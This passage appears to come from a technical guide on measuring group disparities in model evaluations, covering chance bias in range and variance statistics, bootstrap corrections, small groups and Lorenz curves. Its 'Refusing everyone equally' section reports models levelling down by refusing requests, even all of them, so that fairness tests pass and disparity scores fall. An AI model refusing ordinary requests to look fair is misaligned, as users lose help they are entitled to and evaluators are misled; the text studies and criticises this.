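The same thing happens with language models that can read images. On Facet, where the models judged whether a person's face was visible, LLaVA-1.6 34B had a gap of 0.72 points between men and women, against 6.04 for Qwen2.5-VL 72B. But LLaVA scored lower for both groups, at about 58 and 59 percent, compared with about 64 and 70 for Qwen.

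For text, the evidence that reducing disparities worsens performance is more mixed. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) reports that debiasing raised the models' error at predicting hidden words by 12 to 56 percent, though adding the prediction task back into training reversed much of the increase. These overall figures don't show which groups' text the models handled worse. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026), which covers image and text generation, reports that reducing disparities typically worsened results for the best-performing group. For images, one method cut the gap between groups to 0.08 on a standard measure of error, while overall error rose from 2.34 to 2.75.

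Other recent studies found no such drop in performance. *Self-Debias* (2026) trained a model to correct its own biased reasoning, and reports 97.0 on the bias benchmark BBQ with accuracy still high on science questions (93.1) and school mathematics (87.6). *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) debiased diffusion language models, which fill in a text in several passes, without a significant loss on tests of general knowledge or instruction following. Levelling down is therefore avoidable, but an average on general benchmarks can stay the same while results worsen for one group and improve for another. Ruling that out requires scores for each group before and after debiasing.

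For example, a legal settlement required Meta to reduce differences in which groups saw certain ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that Meta's system reduced the variance that the settlement measured, but also made the ads more expensive, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated such a platform. When advertisers competed strongly for the same users, the platform's best way to satisfy a fairness rule was to show the ad less often to the better-off group. Requiring the same total number of views as before prevented this levelling down. A developer could similarly require a debiased model to answer at least as many requests correctly as the old one, so that gains for other groups would have to make up for any group's loss.

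### Refusing everyone equally

A language model can also level down by refusing requests. If it starts refusing half of all requests at random, each group's rate of harmful answers falls by half, and so does the difference between groups.

If each group's success rate halves, the range halves too. For Model A, the ratio of failure rates would fall from 3.00 to 1.18, which looks like a large improvement even though every group gets fewer right answers.

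In the extreme case, a model that refuses every request can pass a fairness test. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating generative models, gives an example rule that flags a model if refusal rates differ by more than 0.10 between groups or if more than 5 percent of any group's answers contain a stereotype. A model that refuses everything scores 0 on both measures. The paper also recommends publishing each group's refusal rate, which would reveal the blanket refusals.

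When a model refuses more prompts about one group, the refusals can even make that group look better treated. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small open-weight models about American and North Korean people with mental health conditions. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused, and on questions about social situations it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans.

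The researchers then scored the answers with seven bias detectors, first without the refusals and then with them. The detectors that could distinguish between answers mostly scored polite refusals as unbiased. Including the refusals lowered the ratio of North Korean to American bias from 2.16 to 1.95 with a word list, from 2.38 to 2.03 with Llama as the judge, and from 4.96 to 3.78 with Mistral as the judge.

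Dilution accounts for most of the fall in Llama's ratio. Without refusals there were 137 North Korean and 160 American answers, and with them there were 180 of each. Counting every refusal as unbiased multiplies the ratio by 137/160, which lowers it from 2.38 to 2.04. One other word list gave a higher ratio with refusals, but only because it contained "can", which matched "I can't".

Kashif and colleagues likewise recommend publishing each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in the remaining answers. Counting refusals as failures would also expose the problem, since Llama answered only 17 of the 60 North Korean prompts about social situations and 2 of the 60 about practical decisions such as housing assistance.

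## Separating real disparities from chance

Model C has a range of 0 only because the scores in the worked example are exact. In a real test with 100 prompts per group, chance alone would give it a measured range of about 0.11 on average, although it treats all five groups alike. That is nearly three times Model D's true range of 0.04.

An unsigned statistic, such as the range or the variance, is above zero whenever the measured scores differ, whichever group is ahead. Chance alone can make the scores differ, so the statistic's average is above zero even for a model with no real disparity. A signed gap between two groups chosen in advance doesn't have this problem, because chance favours each group equally often and the errors cancel over many tests.

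### How large a range to expect from chance

Suppose $K$ groups all have the same true success rate $p$, and the evaluator tests $n$ prompts per group. The expected range is approximately

$$d_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The square root is the standard error of one group's score, or how far the score typically falls from the true rate. The factor $d_K$ is the average distance between the highest and lowest of $K$ random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. It is 1.13 for two groups, 2.33 for five and 4.32 for forty. With a true rate of 0.90 and 100 prompts per group, the standard error is 0.03, so the expected range is about 0.07 for five groups and 0.13 for forty.

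*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) simulates the same effect for systems that detect harmful messages in several languages, with a true error rate of 10 percent in every language. The table gives the average range in percentage points.

| Languages compared | 50 cases each | 100 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
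| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

If a system serves twenty languages equally well and each is tested on 100 cases, the lowest-scoring language will typically still be 11 points behind the highest. Testing four times as many cases per language only halves that gap.

The worst-group score is too low on average for the same reason. If every group has a true rate of 0.90 and 100 prompts, the lowest of five scores averages about 0.865 and the lowest of forty about 0.835.

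Ratios of failure rates are especially unstable, because a few more or fewer errors can change a small rate by a large factor. Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates*, simulated face recognition tests with an error rate of 2.5 percent and ten attempts per person. They resampled the results and recorded the largest change in any group's error rate. With 400 people in six groups, the 95th percentile of that change was 3 percentage points when measured as a difference and a factor of 290 when measured as a ratio. The ratio was so large because some groups had almost no errors. With 1,200 people, the 95th percentiles were 1.6 points and a factor of 2.5.

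### Correcting the variance

Lum and colleagues tested six statistics: the range, the ratio, the largest deviation, the mean absolute deviation, the variance and the generalised entropy index. They divided 5,000 simulated people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups, so each group had between 1,000 and about 33 people. The groups' true success rates were evenly spaced from a lower limit, which they varied, to 0.90. Over 1,000 runs of each setting, all six statistics were too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups.

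This can distort comparisons between different groupings of the same people. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 0.90 for all 5,000 people. The expected range is about 0.06 if the evaluator divides them into 15 equal age groups, and about 0.12 if the evaluator divides them into 40 equal language groups. The disparity would therefore look larger by language than by age.

For most of these statistics, the size of the error has no simple formula. The variance is an exception. Let $V_{\text{measured}}$ be the variance of the measured scores $Y_k$ and $V_{\text{true}}$ the variance of the groups' true rates $\mu_k$, both with $K-1$ as the divisor. If $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of group $k$'s score, then

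$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{measured}}]=V_{\text{true}}+\frac{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_K^2}{K}.$$

The expected variance is the true variance plus the average squared standard error. Chance errors are positive about as often as negative, but they add to the variance instead of cancelling because their squares are always positive. The table applies the formula to the worked example with 100 prompts per group.

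| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True variance, dividing by $K-1$ | 0.0080 | 0.0097 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| Average squared standard error | 0.0011 | 0.0014 | 0.0024 | 0.0002 |
| Expected measured variance | 0.0091 | 0.0111 | 0.0024 | 0.0005 |

Model C's expected variance is more than four times Model D's, although only D has any real disparity. A score near 0.60 varies more by chance than a score near 0.99, so an uncorrected comparison penalises the less accurate model for chance variation as well as for its lower accuracy.

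The correction subtracts an estimate of the average squared standard error. For a share of right answers, Lum and colleagues estimate each squared standard error as $Y_k(1-Y_k)/n_k$. Dividing by $n_k-1$ instead removes a slight underestimate that matters for very small groups. The same approach also corrects the variances in earlier sections, which divide by $K$ or weight groups by their share of users. With weights $w_k$ that add up to 1, the amount to subtract is $\sum_k w_k(1-w_k)\sigma_k^2$.

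The corrected variance can be negative, and often is when the true variance is 0. Lum and colleagues follow the usual convention and replace negative values with 0. That makes sense for a single published figure, but it brings back some of the upward bias because it raises the negative estimates and leaves the overestimates unchanged. An evaluator who averages results over many models or tests should keep the negative values.

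### Why ordinary bootstrapping fails

A corrected estimate still needs an interval to show how precise it is. The usual method is the bootstrap, which samples with replacement from the test results many times and recalculates the statistic for each sample. The middle 95 percent of these values form the interval.

This method fails for an unsigned statistic even with the correction. Suppose 100 groups of 50 people all have a true success rate of 0.80. The squared standard error of each score is 0.0032, so the variance of the measured scores will be about 0.0032. These scores already contain chance errors, and bootstrap resampling adds a second round. The variance in a bootstrap sample is therefore about 0.0063. Subtracting 0.0032 once leaves about 0.003, so the interval lies well above the true variance of 0.

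The "double-corrected" estimator from Lum and colleagues subtracts both rounds. If $Y_k^*$ is a group's score in a bootstrap sample, the amount to subtract is the average over all groups of

$$\left(2-\frac{1}{n_k}\right)\frac{Y_k^*(1-Y_k^*)}{n_k}.$$

The researchers compared the three estimators in 1,000 simulated tests of 5,000 people in 100 groups. The groups had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90, and their true rates were either all 0.80 or spread evenly from 0.10 to 0.90. The table shows how often a 95 percent interval contained the true variance.

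| | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates, equal group sizes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Equal rates, unequal group sizes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal rates, equal group sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal rates, unequal group sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups truly performed alike, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true disparity of 0. The single correction would do better with fewer groups. With five groups, the bootstrap results would vary so much that many intervals would reach 0.

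Bootstrapping the range has the same flaw. In simulations with ten languages, Sabadin and colleagues found that the bootstrap interval never included a true range of 0 and included a true range of 10 points only 64 to 76 percent of the time. Fairlearn also bootstraps its intervals, so a Fairlearn interval for the range that excludes 0 is not evidence of a disparity.

Lum and colleagues also show that the correction can change a conclusion about real data. They trained a classifier on the Adult income data, and it classified 87.3 percent of the test set correctly. They compared its results across five racial groups, eight age groups and the 40 combinations of race and age. The smallest racial group made up 0.9 percent of the test set, and the oldest age group 0.1 percent, or about 15 people.

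One group score was the true positive rate, the share of high earners whom the classifier correctly identified. The uncorrected intervals for its variance across groups excluded 0, which suggested clear disparities by race and age, but the double-corrected intervals included 0. The smallest groups contain so few high earners that the test could have missed a large gap, so this result doesn't establish that the classifier served all the groups equally.

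### Chance in recent audits of language models

Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, tested six models from 2023 and 2024 for stereotypes about gender, race and religion. The test used 12,000 Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German. For each post, a model chose ten times between a stereotypical completion and its opposite. If it chose the stereotype $X$ times out of $k$, its score was

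$$B=\frac{2\,\lvert X-k/2\rvert}{k}.$$

An even split scores 0 and a unanimous choice scores 1, whether the model always picked the stereotype or its opposite. But a model that chose at random would split its ten answers evenly only about a quarter of the time, so its expected score is about 0.246, not 0. For any even number of repetitions $k$, the expected score is $\binom{k}{k/2}/2^k$, which is 0.5 for two repetitions and about 0.08 for a hundred. Scores from audits with different numbers of repetitions are therefore not comparable.

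The three open-weight models averaged more than 0.246 in every language. The three commercial models averaged less, except Gemini 1.5 Pro in German, at 0.250. An average of 0.207, such as Claude 3 Opus's, is lower than random choice would produce, though it might look like a mild bias. One possible reason is that the answers weren't independent. For example, a model that always picked the first option would score 0 if the stereotype came first in exactly half of the repetitions. Sun likewise recommends checking for dependence and warns that a score above or below 0.246 doesn't establish which way a model leans.

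*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the effect of chance from its results. It measures how often models refuse requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's, such as displacing a superior at work. Each of the 576 requests appears in eight languages, and a model's language bias is the range of its refusal rates across those languages.

To estimate the range expected from chance, they randomly reassigned each request's eight results (refused or not refused) to the eight languages, recalculated the range, and repeated this thousands of times. The shuffling removes any link between language and refusal but preserves how often the model refuses each request. The table gives figures for six of the 22 models, in percentage points.

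| Model | Expected from chance | Measured range | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling 3.0 Flash | 3.5 | 20.0 | 16.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.7 | 15.8 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.5 | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.6 |

For 20 of the 22 models, the range was larger than chance could plausibly explain. Chance would account for more than half of Kimi K3's range and all of Gemma's. The chance baseline differs between models, mainly because a model that rarely refuses has little room for differences between languages.

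Martorell and colleagues made a similar correction when they tested whether models favour one side in requests that involve the United States, China and their allies. They swapped the nationalities of the user and the person who would be affected, and counted the requests for which the model's response changed. They measured bias as the absolute difference between the shares of changes in each direction. If only four responses change and they split three to one, the bias is 0.5, but chance alone would produce an average of 0.375. After they subtracted the value expected from chance, the average bias was 0.14. As a check, they repeated the test with pairs of neutral countries in random order, which should show no bias, and got −0.004.

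A baseline must also involve the same number of groups as the result. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) correct an earlier draft of *AgentFairBench* that broke this rule. They had given models identical job, loan and medical profiles under names that suggested six combinations of race and gender. In the draft, they divided the range of results across the six names by the typical difference between two runs with the same name, and interpreted the ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity. But the range of six random results is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so nearly all of the ratio came from comparing six groups with two runs.

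Their new version uses a baseline for six groups and adds a test of whether the same names consistently score higher. The two methods gave different results. In two combinations of model and task, the range was above the baseline, but no group scored consistently higher. In four hiring tests, the range was unremarkable, but the groups differed consistently, and names typical of white men scored lowest. These differences were less than a third of the standard deviation between repeated runs. A range can therefore miss a small disparity that a test of consistency would find.

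### When the same prompt gets different answers

Many audits change only a person's race or gender in a prompt and report the flip rate, which is how often the model's decision changes. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often decisions change when the prompt stays the same. The study ran a medical agent ten times on each of 16 invented patient cases. The agent's decisions differed in 8.7 percent of pairs of runs with the same prompt. The rate was lowest for moving a patient to intensive care (2.2 percent) and highest for advising caution with controlled drugs (17.9 percent). Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent.

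If the agent chooses an action with probability $p$ for one description of the patient and $q$ for another, the expected flip rate is

$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)=\frac{2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)}{2}+(p-q)^2.$$

The flip rate equals the average rate at which identical runs disagree plus the square of the real disparity, so a difference of 10 percentage points adds only 1 point. For example, if $p=0.5$ for the first description and $q=0.6$ for the second, the flip rate is 0.50. Identical runs with the first description also disagree half the time, so comparing these two figures would suggest no disparity. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that a flip rate no higher than the baseline isn't evidence of fairness, and recommend testing whether changes go more often in one direction.

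*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports how often identical runs disagree and the smallest disparity its test could detect. Translating a question changes its wording as well as its language, so *Lost in Translation: Why Lower Bias Scores Don't Mean Fairer Models* (2026) measures the baseline for comparisons between languages by rewording questions in English.

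### Planning and reporting a test

The smallest group should determine the sample size. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that when most groups have an error rate of 10 percent, about 200 cases per group give an 80 percent chance of detecting one group with an error rate 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 per group. In the worked example, groups 4 and 5 each make up 5 percent of users, so an evaluator who samples ordinary traffic needs 4,000 prompts to get 200 from each. Choosing 200 prompts from every group takes only 1,000, and the evaluator can still weight the scores by share of users.

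The evaluator can publish the measured range next to the range expected if all groups had the same true rate. To estimate the expected range, a program shuffles the results among the groups many times, keeping each group's size fixed. The share of shuffles with a range at least as large as the measured one is a p-value, much like those in significance tests for employment discrimination. If every group has the same prompts, the program should shuffle results within each prompt, as in PowerBench. If many prompts come from one template, the program should move their results together, because they aren't independent.

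Subtracting the expected range from the measured one can underestimate the true range. With 100 prompts per group, Model A's measured range would average about 0.23, and shuffling would give about 0.08. The difference is 0.15, but the true range is 0.20. When one group really is far behind, chance has less influence on which groups come first and last, so subtracting the full expected range removes too much. The corrected variance doesn't have this problem, and its square root is in the same units as the scores.

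To choose between two models, the evaluator needs an interval for the difference between their statistics, because two separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear. One method is to draw bootstrap samples of prompts, use each sample for both models, and calculate the difference between their double-corrected variances each time. Negative variances should stay negative in this calculation rather than being set to zero.

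For Models A and B, the true variances differ by 0.0017. With 100 prompts per group and unrelated errors, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.0055, roughly three times the true difference. A typical 95 percent interval would need about 4,000 prompts per group to exclude 0.

Testing both models on the same prompts usually makes a comparison of their accuracy more precise, because a hard set of prompts lowers both scores. The added precision reduces the number of prompts needed, but *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that with three of five common tools, users who apply this reduction to the sample size for one model end up with half the prompts they need.

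Testing two models on the same prompts can make a comparison of their disparities less precise. If group 3's prompts happen to be hard, Model A's variance rises because group 3 is already its worst-served group, while Model B's variance falls because group 3 is one of its best-served groups. The two variances move in opposite directions, so the difference between them is more affected by chance. Shared prompts help most when both models do badly for the same groups, as two versions of one model often do.

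### What to do about small groups

Some evaluators avoid noisy scores by leaving out groups below a minimum size. Lum and colleagues warn that this can further marginalise already marginalised people. Suppose an evaluator draws 500 prompts in proportion to each group's share of users and excludes any group with fewer than 50. Groups 4 and 5, the only groups Model B serves badly, have 25 each, so both are excluded. Model B then scores 0.89 for every remaining group, which gives it a range of 0, while Model A's range is still 0.20.

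Setting a minimum group size therefore means accepting that the test may miss a disparity in a small group to avoid reporting one that might be due to chance. That may be reasonable for a headline figure, but not for a test meant to protect small groups. The evaluator can instead collect more prompts for these groups, or publish their scores with wide intervals and state that the test can't determine whether a disparity exists. Merging small groups with others works only if the model serves the merged groups similarly.

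Partial pooling is another option. It moves each group's score towards the overall average, and moves uncertain scores further. In a simple version, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu_k=\lambda_k Y_k+(1-\lambda_k)\bar Y,\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_k^2},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the groups' true rates. Suppose the average is 0.85, $\tau$ is 0.05, and a group gets 18 right answers out of 25, a score of 0.72. Then $\lambda_k$ is 0.24 and the estimate is 0.82. With the same score from 400 prompts, the estimate would be 0.74.

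Several studies have found that Bayesian methods give better estimates for small groups. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) found that a hierarchical model gave more stable results than raw rates when the data were very sparse. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) simulated six groups, one with 5 percent of the data. A Bayesian estimate was more accurate than the raw estimate at every sample size, while a bootstrap estimate was slightly less accurate than the raw estimate in small samples. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) also uses a Bayesian method for sparse groups.

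*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy et al., 2024) estimates a small group's score partly from larger groups that share some of its attributes. A score for older Black women, for example, can draw on results for older people, Black people and women. This was considerably more accurate than scoring each group separately, especially for small groups. But if a model fails older Black women in a way that doesn't affect the larger groups, the regression could hide that failure. The paper also tests how well the regression fits the data, which can reveal such a pattern if there are enough results to detect it.

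Pooling improves accuracy on average, but its errors fall mainly on small groups with unusual scores. If the true rate of the group with 25 prompts is 0.72, pooling shrinks its gap from 13 points to 3. Pooled scores are also closer together than the true rates, so a range or variance calculated from them will usually be too low. An evaluator can avoid this by drawing many plausible sets of true rates from the fitted model and calculating the statistic for each set. The raw scores and sample sizes should appear next to the pooled scores, so that readers can see how far pooling has moved each score.

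## Testing whether the ranking of models survives

Two reasonable statistics can rank two models differently by inequality even when the scores are exact, as they do for Models A and B. An evaluator should therefore check which other statistics give the same ranking before quoting it. Computing a few of them is a start, but a curve that economists draw for incomes can answer the question for a whole class of statistics at once.

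### Lorenz curves

A Lorenz curve plots running shares of a total. The evaluator sorts the group scores from lowest to highest, adds them up one group at a time, and divides each running total by the sum of all the scores:

$$L_k=\frac{y_{(1)}+\dots+y_{(k)}}{y_{(1)}+\dots+y_{(K)}}.$$

If five groups all score the same, the cumulative shares are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent, which form a straight line. If the scores are unequal, the curve falls below that line, and the Gini index is twice the area between the line and the curve.

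The economist Anthony Atkinson proved in 1970 that when two distributions have the same average, the one whose Lorenz curve is nowhere lower has at least as much total welfare, however quickly the value of extra income falls. Later economists extended the result to inequality indices. If one model's curve is nowhere below another's and somewhere above it, the first model is more equal on every index that satisfies anonymity, scale invariance and the transfer principle. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on which of these indices is used.

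The result for curves that don't cross follows from the running-total test for the transfer principle, because dividing each list of scores by its own average leaves a relative index unchanged. If the curves cross, we can build an index by adding a tiny multiple of the Gini index to $1-L_k$, the share held by all but the lowest $k$ groups. This index satisfies the three axioms for any $k$, and it shows less disparity for whichever model has the higher curve at that $k$.

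| Share of the total held by | A, successes | B, successes | D, successes | A, failures | B, failures | D, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 16.3% | 17.4% | 19.4% | 14.3% | 12.1% | 9.1% |
| Lowest two | 37.2% | 34.7% | 39.3% | 28.6% | 24.2% | 18.2% |
| Lowest three | 58.1% | 56.5% | 59.5% | 42.9% | 36.3% | 27.3% |
| Lowest four | 79.1% | 78.2% | 79.8% | 57.1% | 68.1% | 54.5% |

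The curves for Models A and B cross for both failures and successes, so the transfer principle cannot rank the two models in either case.

Model D's success curve is above Model A's at every point, so D is more equal than A by every relative index that satisfies the transfer principle. D's failure curve is below A's at every point, so every such index ranks A as more equal when computed on failures. An evaluator who computed the Gini index, the Theil index and the coefficient of variation on success rates would find D more equal on all three. The choice to count successes and use relative measures guarantees this agreement, so it is not strong confirmation that D is more equal.

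For absolute statistics, the corresponding curve plots running totals of each group's difference from the average. These totals are −0.160, −0.120, −0.080 and −0.040 for A, and −0.028, −0.036, −0.024 and −0.012 for D. D's curve is higher throughout, so D is more equal than A on every absolute index that satisfies the transfer principle. Counting failures instead of successes puts the same totals in reverse order, so it can't change this result. The curves for A and B cross here too.

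Statistics that satisfy only the weak transfer principle cannot reverse these rankings, although they may show two models as tied. The ranking from the relative curve applies to the ratio of highest to lowest, and the ranking from the absolute curve applies to the range, the largest deviation and the mean absolute deviation.

A third curve takes the level of service into account by plotting running totals of the raw scores, without dividing by anything. D's curve is above all the others and C's is below them, so any measure that rises with every score and satisfies the transfer principle must put D first and C last. This explains why changing the aversion to inequality never changed either model's rank in the table of equally distributed equivalents.

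These results give every group equal weight. Weighting groups by their number of users removes the crossing, and Model B's success curve is then never below Model A's. But the margin is tiny. The worst-served tenth of users has 8.142 percent of the total in B and 8.140 percent in A, and lowering B's two worst scores by 0.001 would make the curves cross again.

Looking at the worst group alone is not a safe shortcut. *On the Fairness of Randomized Trials for Recommendation with Heterogeneous Demographics* (2020) builds a Lorenz curve from group scores and suggests the worst group's score as a stand-in for the Gini index, because that score limits how high the index can go. With $K$ groups the limit is

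$$\frac{K-1}{K}\left(1-\frac{\min_k y_k}{\bar y}\right).$$

It is 0.149 for Model A and 0.106 for Model B, while the Gini indices themselves are 0.037 and 0.053, in the opposite order.

### When the curves cross

A crossing means that the choice of statistic decides the ranking, and the evaluator can then find out where the order changes. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, describe many common statistics as versions of one formula, the generalised mean. Applied to the gaps between each group and the average, it is

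$$M_p=\left(\frac1K\sum_k\lvert y_k-\bar y\rvert^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

An exponent $p$ of 1 gives the mean absolute deviation, 2 gives the standard deviation, and an infinite exponent gives the largest deviation. Raising $p$ puts more weight on the largest gaps. Model B is more unequal than Model A up to an exponent of about 2.6, above which A is more unequal. Reporting that exponent shows readers that the ranking is the same under the mean absolute deviation and the standard deviation but reverses at an exponent slightly above 2.

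### Studies that changed more than the formula

Several studies have found that different bias measures give conflicting results for language models. Most of these studies changed the prompts or the grading along with the formula, so any of these changes could have caused the conflict.

*Quantifying Metric and Model Agreement in Bias Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Asgari, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied seven bias metrics to eight models and nine collections of text. It introduced one score for how well metrics agree in their bias rankings and another for how well models agree. Metrics of the same general type were often only weakly related. HONEST, which looks for hurtful completions, was independent of metrics for toxic language, although both score the text a model writes. The Context Association Test and Language Modeling Bias were uncorrelated, even though both use the probabilities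 a model assigns to text. The bias rankings of DeepSeek's models ran in the opposite direction to those of most other models, so a fix that works for one family may not work for another.

These metrics measure different behaviour, so a model can avoid toxic language and still prefer stereotyped sentences. Low agreement between such metrics is a good reason not to treat any one of them as a measure of bias in general. It does not show that applying a different disparity statistic to the same group scores would change the ranking of models.

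Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) kept more constant in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*. They ranked five models by three methods, using the same nationalities throughout and similar numbers of prompts for two of the methods. The first method was accuracy on BBQ. The second used leading questions, such as why people of some nationality are so entitled, and had Llama 3.1 70B judge the answers. The third changed the nationality or gender in a prompt and measured how much the sentiment of the answers changed.

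On nationality, Llama 3.1 8B came last by BBQ accuracy, second by the judge and third by sentiment. On gender, Flan-T5-XL came first by the judge and last by sentiment. Berrayana and colleagues attribute Llama's poor BBQ result partly to how often it answered "Not answerable" when the correct answer was a name, a response that tends to score well under the other methods.

Only the sentiment method compares groups. BBQ accuracy and the share of biased answers are averages over all the prompts, so they would be the same whether one nationality got all the bad answers or every nationality got a few. The judge was also one of the five models in the ranking. The sentiment score uses the largest distance between any two groups. With about 300 prompts and 31 nationalities, each nationality had roughly ten answers, so the largest of the 465 distances will be high by chance alone.

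The judge's results also depend on the formula used to summarize its ratings. Berrayana and colleagues measure bias as the share of answers that the judge rates below 6 out of 10, where 10 means unbiased. They prefer this share to an average because they want a model with half its ratings at 0 and half at 10 to look worse than a model that always gets 5. But their cut-off makes the second model look worse, because all of its answers count as biased and only half of the first model's do.

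### Same outputs, different statistics

*RupeeBias* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the formula. It audits the economic guidance that models give to Indian users, with prompts that differ only in a demographic identifier. From the same outputs, it computes both the average percentage gap and the share of comparisons with a gap above 10 percent. Gemini 3 Flash had a smaller average gap than Claude Haiku 4.5 (8.1 against 11.8 percent), but more of its comparisons exceeded the threshold (24 to 25 percent, against about 19), so Haiku's large gaps seem to be rarer but bigger. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini followed in the same order on both statistics, so only one of the ten pairs of models changed order.

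Even the rule for choosing which version of each method to compare can change which method ranks first. Han and colleagues trained many versions of four debiasing methods to predict people's professions from short biographies, with 28 professions and four demographic groups. They used seven rules to pick versions, each rule selecting one version of every method. One rule picked the version with the highest accuracy, for example, and another picked the fairest among versions within 5 points of the original accuracy. They scored the chosen versions by their combined distance from perfect accuracy and fairness. Each of the four methods came first under at least one rule.

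A study can compute many inequality indices without testing whether the ranking of models depends on the index. *Fairboard* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 18 models that outline brain tumours on scans. It computed seven inequality indices over 576 patients for each of 28 performance measures, then pooled the results into one equity rank. The best-performing model also had the best equity rank, and the same four models stayed on top whether equity made up 10 or 90 percent of a combined score.

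That result tests the weight on equity rather than the choice of index, because it uses the seven indices only as a pool. The indices also overlap. The coefficient of variation and the entropy index at $\alpha=2$ always give the same order, so the pool counts one ranking twice. The Theil index and the Atkinson index at an aversion of 0.5 belong to the same family, apart from a change of scale. All seven are relative measures, and if the patients' Lorenz curves for two models don't cross, all seven must rank the models the same way or tie them. An absolute index might still rank them the other way.

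Ruffle and colleagues also report that more accurate models tended to be more equal on all seven indices. For measures where a high score is good, part of this pattern follows from the formula, because a relative index divides by the average and so falls when the average rises and the spread stays the same. The indices compare individual patients, so they don't show whether a model serves one demographic group worse than another.

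Rampisela and colleagues did hold the group scores fixed while varying the statistic. They used four language models from 2024 to recommend films, jobs and music, with and without the users' demographic details in the prompt, which gave eight sets of recommendations for each type of item. For each set, they scored each group by how well the recommendations matched what its users went on to choose, then summarised those scores with ten statistics.

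GLM-4-9B without demographic details ranked first for films on nine of the ten statistics, but first place for music depended on the kind of statistic.

| Music recommendations | GLM-4-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | More equal or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over users | 0.463 | 0.198 | GLM |
| Range | 0.604 | 0.331 | Qwen |
| Standard deviation | 0.130 | 0.091 | Qwen |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.309 | 0.545 | GLM |
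| Gini index | 0.139 | 0.298 | GLM |
| Average of the worst quarter of groups | 0.273 | 0.043 | GLM |

Both columns use prompts with demographic details. Of all eight sets, Qwen's has the smallest range and standard deviation, but also the lowest average and the worst service for its lowest-scoring groups. Its groups average about 0.17, compared with about 0.42 for GLM's, so its low-scoring groups cannot fall far below the average.

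Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two statistics agree over a whole list of models. It is 1 when they give the same order and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and there are $n$ models without ties, it equals

$$1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

For the eight sets of music recommendations, the Gini index has a correlation of 0.98 with the coefficient of variation but only 0.21 with the standard deviation. Replacing one relative index with another hardly changes the ranking here, while switching from an absolute measure to a relative one reorders it. A single listener can also determine the range, because some of the 29 groups in the music data had only one user.

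### A recomputed table

*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) includes enough detail to repeat this exercise from the group scores. The researchers asked open-weight models with 2 to 8 billion parameters whether two photographs showed the same person. For eight of the models, they give the error rates for four ethnic groups, each measured at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. The table below adds four statistics for these error rates, with the model's rank in brackets. Rank 1 is the most equal or, in the last column, the best.

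| Model | Errors (%): African, Caucasian, East Asian, South Asian | Range, points | Gini index, errors | Gini index, successes | Highest group error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B | 4.65, 5.53, 4.31, 3.98 | 1.55 (2) | 0.068 (5) | 0.0033 (1) | 5.53 (1) |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.34, 9.14, 7.49, 5.97 | 3.17 (6) | 0.092 (8) | 0.0072 (4) | 9.14 (2) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.24, 11.07, 10.38, 8.13 | 2.94 (4) | 0.064 (4) | 0.0069 (3) | 11.07 (3) |
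| Idefics3-8B | 8.79, 11.90, 10.72, 8.85 | 3.11 (5) | 0.070 (6) | 0.0078 (6) | 11.90 (4) |
| Valley2 | 16.03, 15.26, 19.91, 13.99 | 5.92 (7) | 0.071 (7) | 0.0138 (7) | 19.91 (5) |
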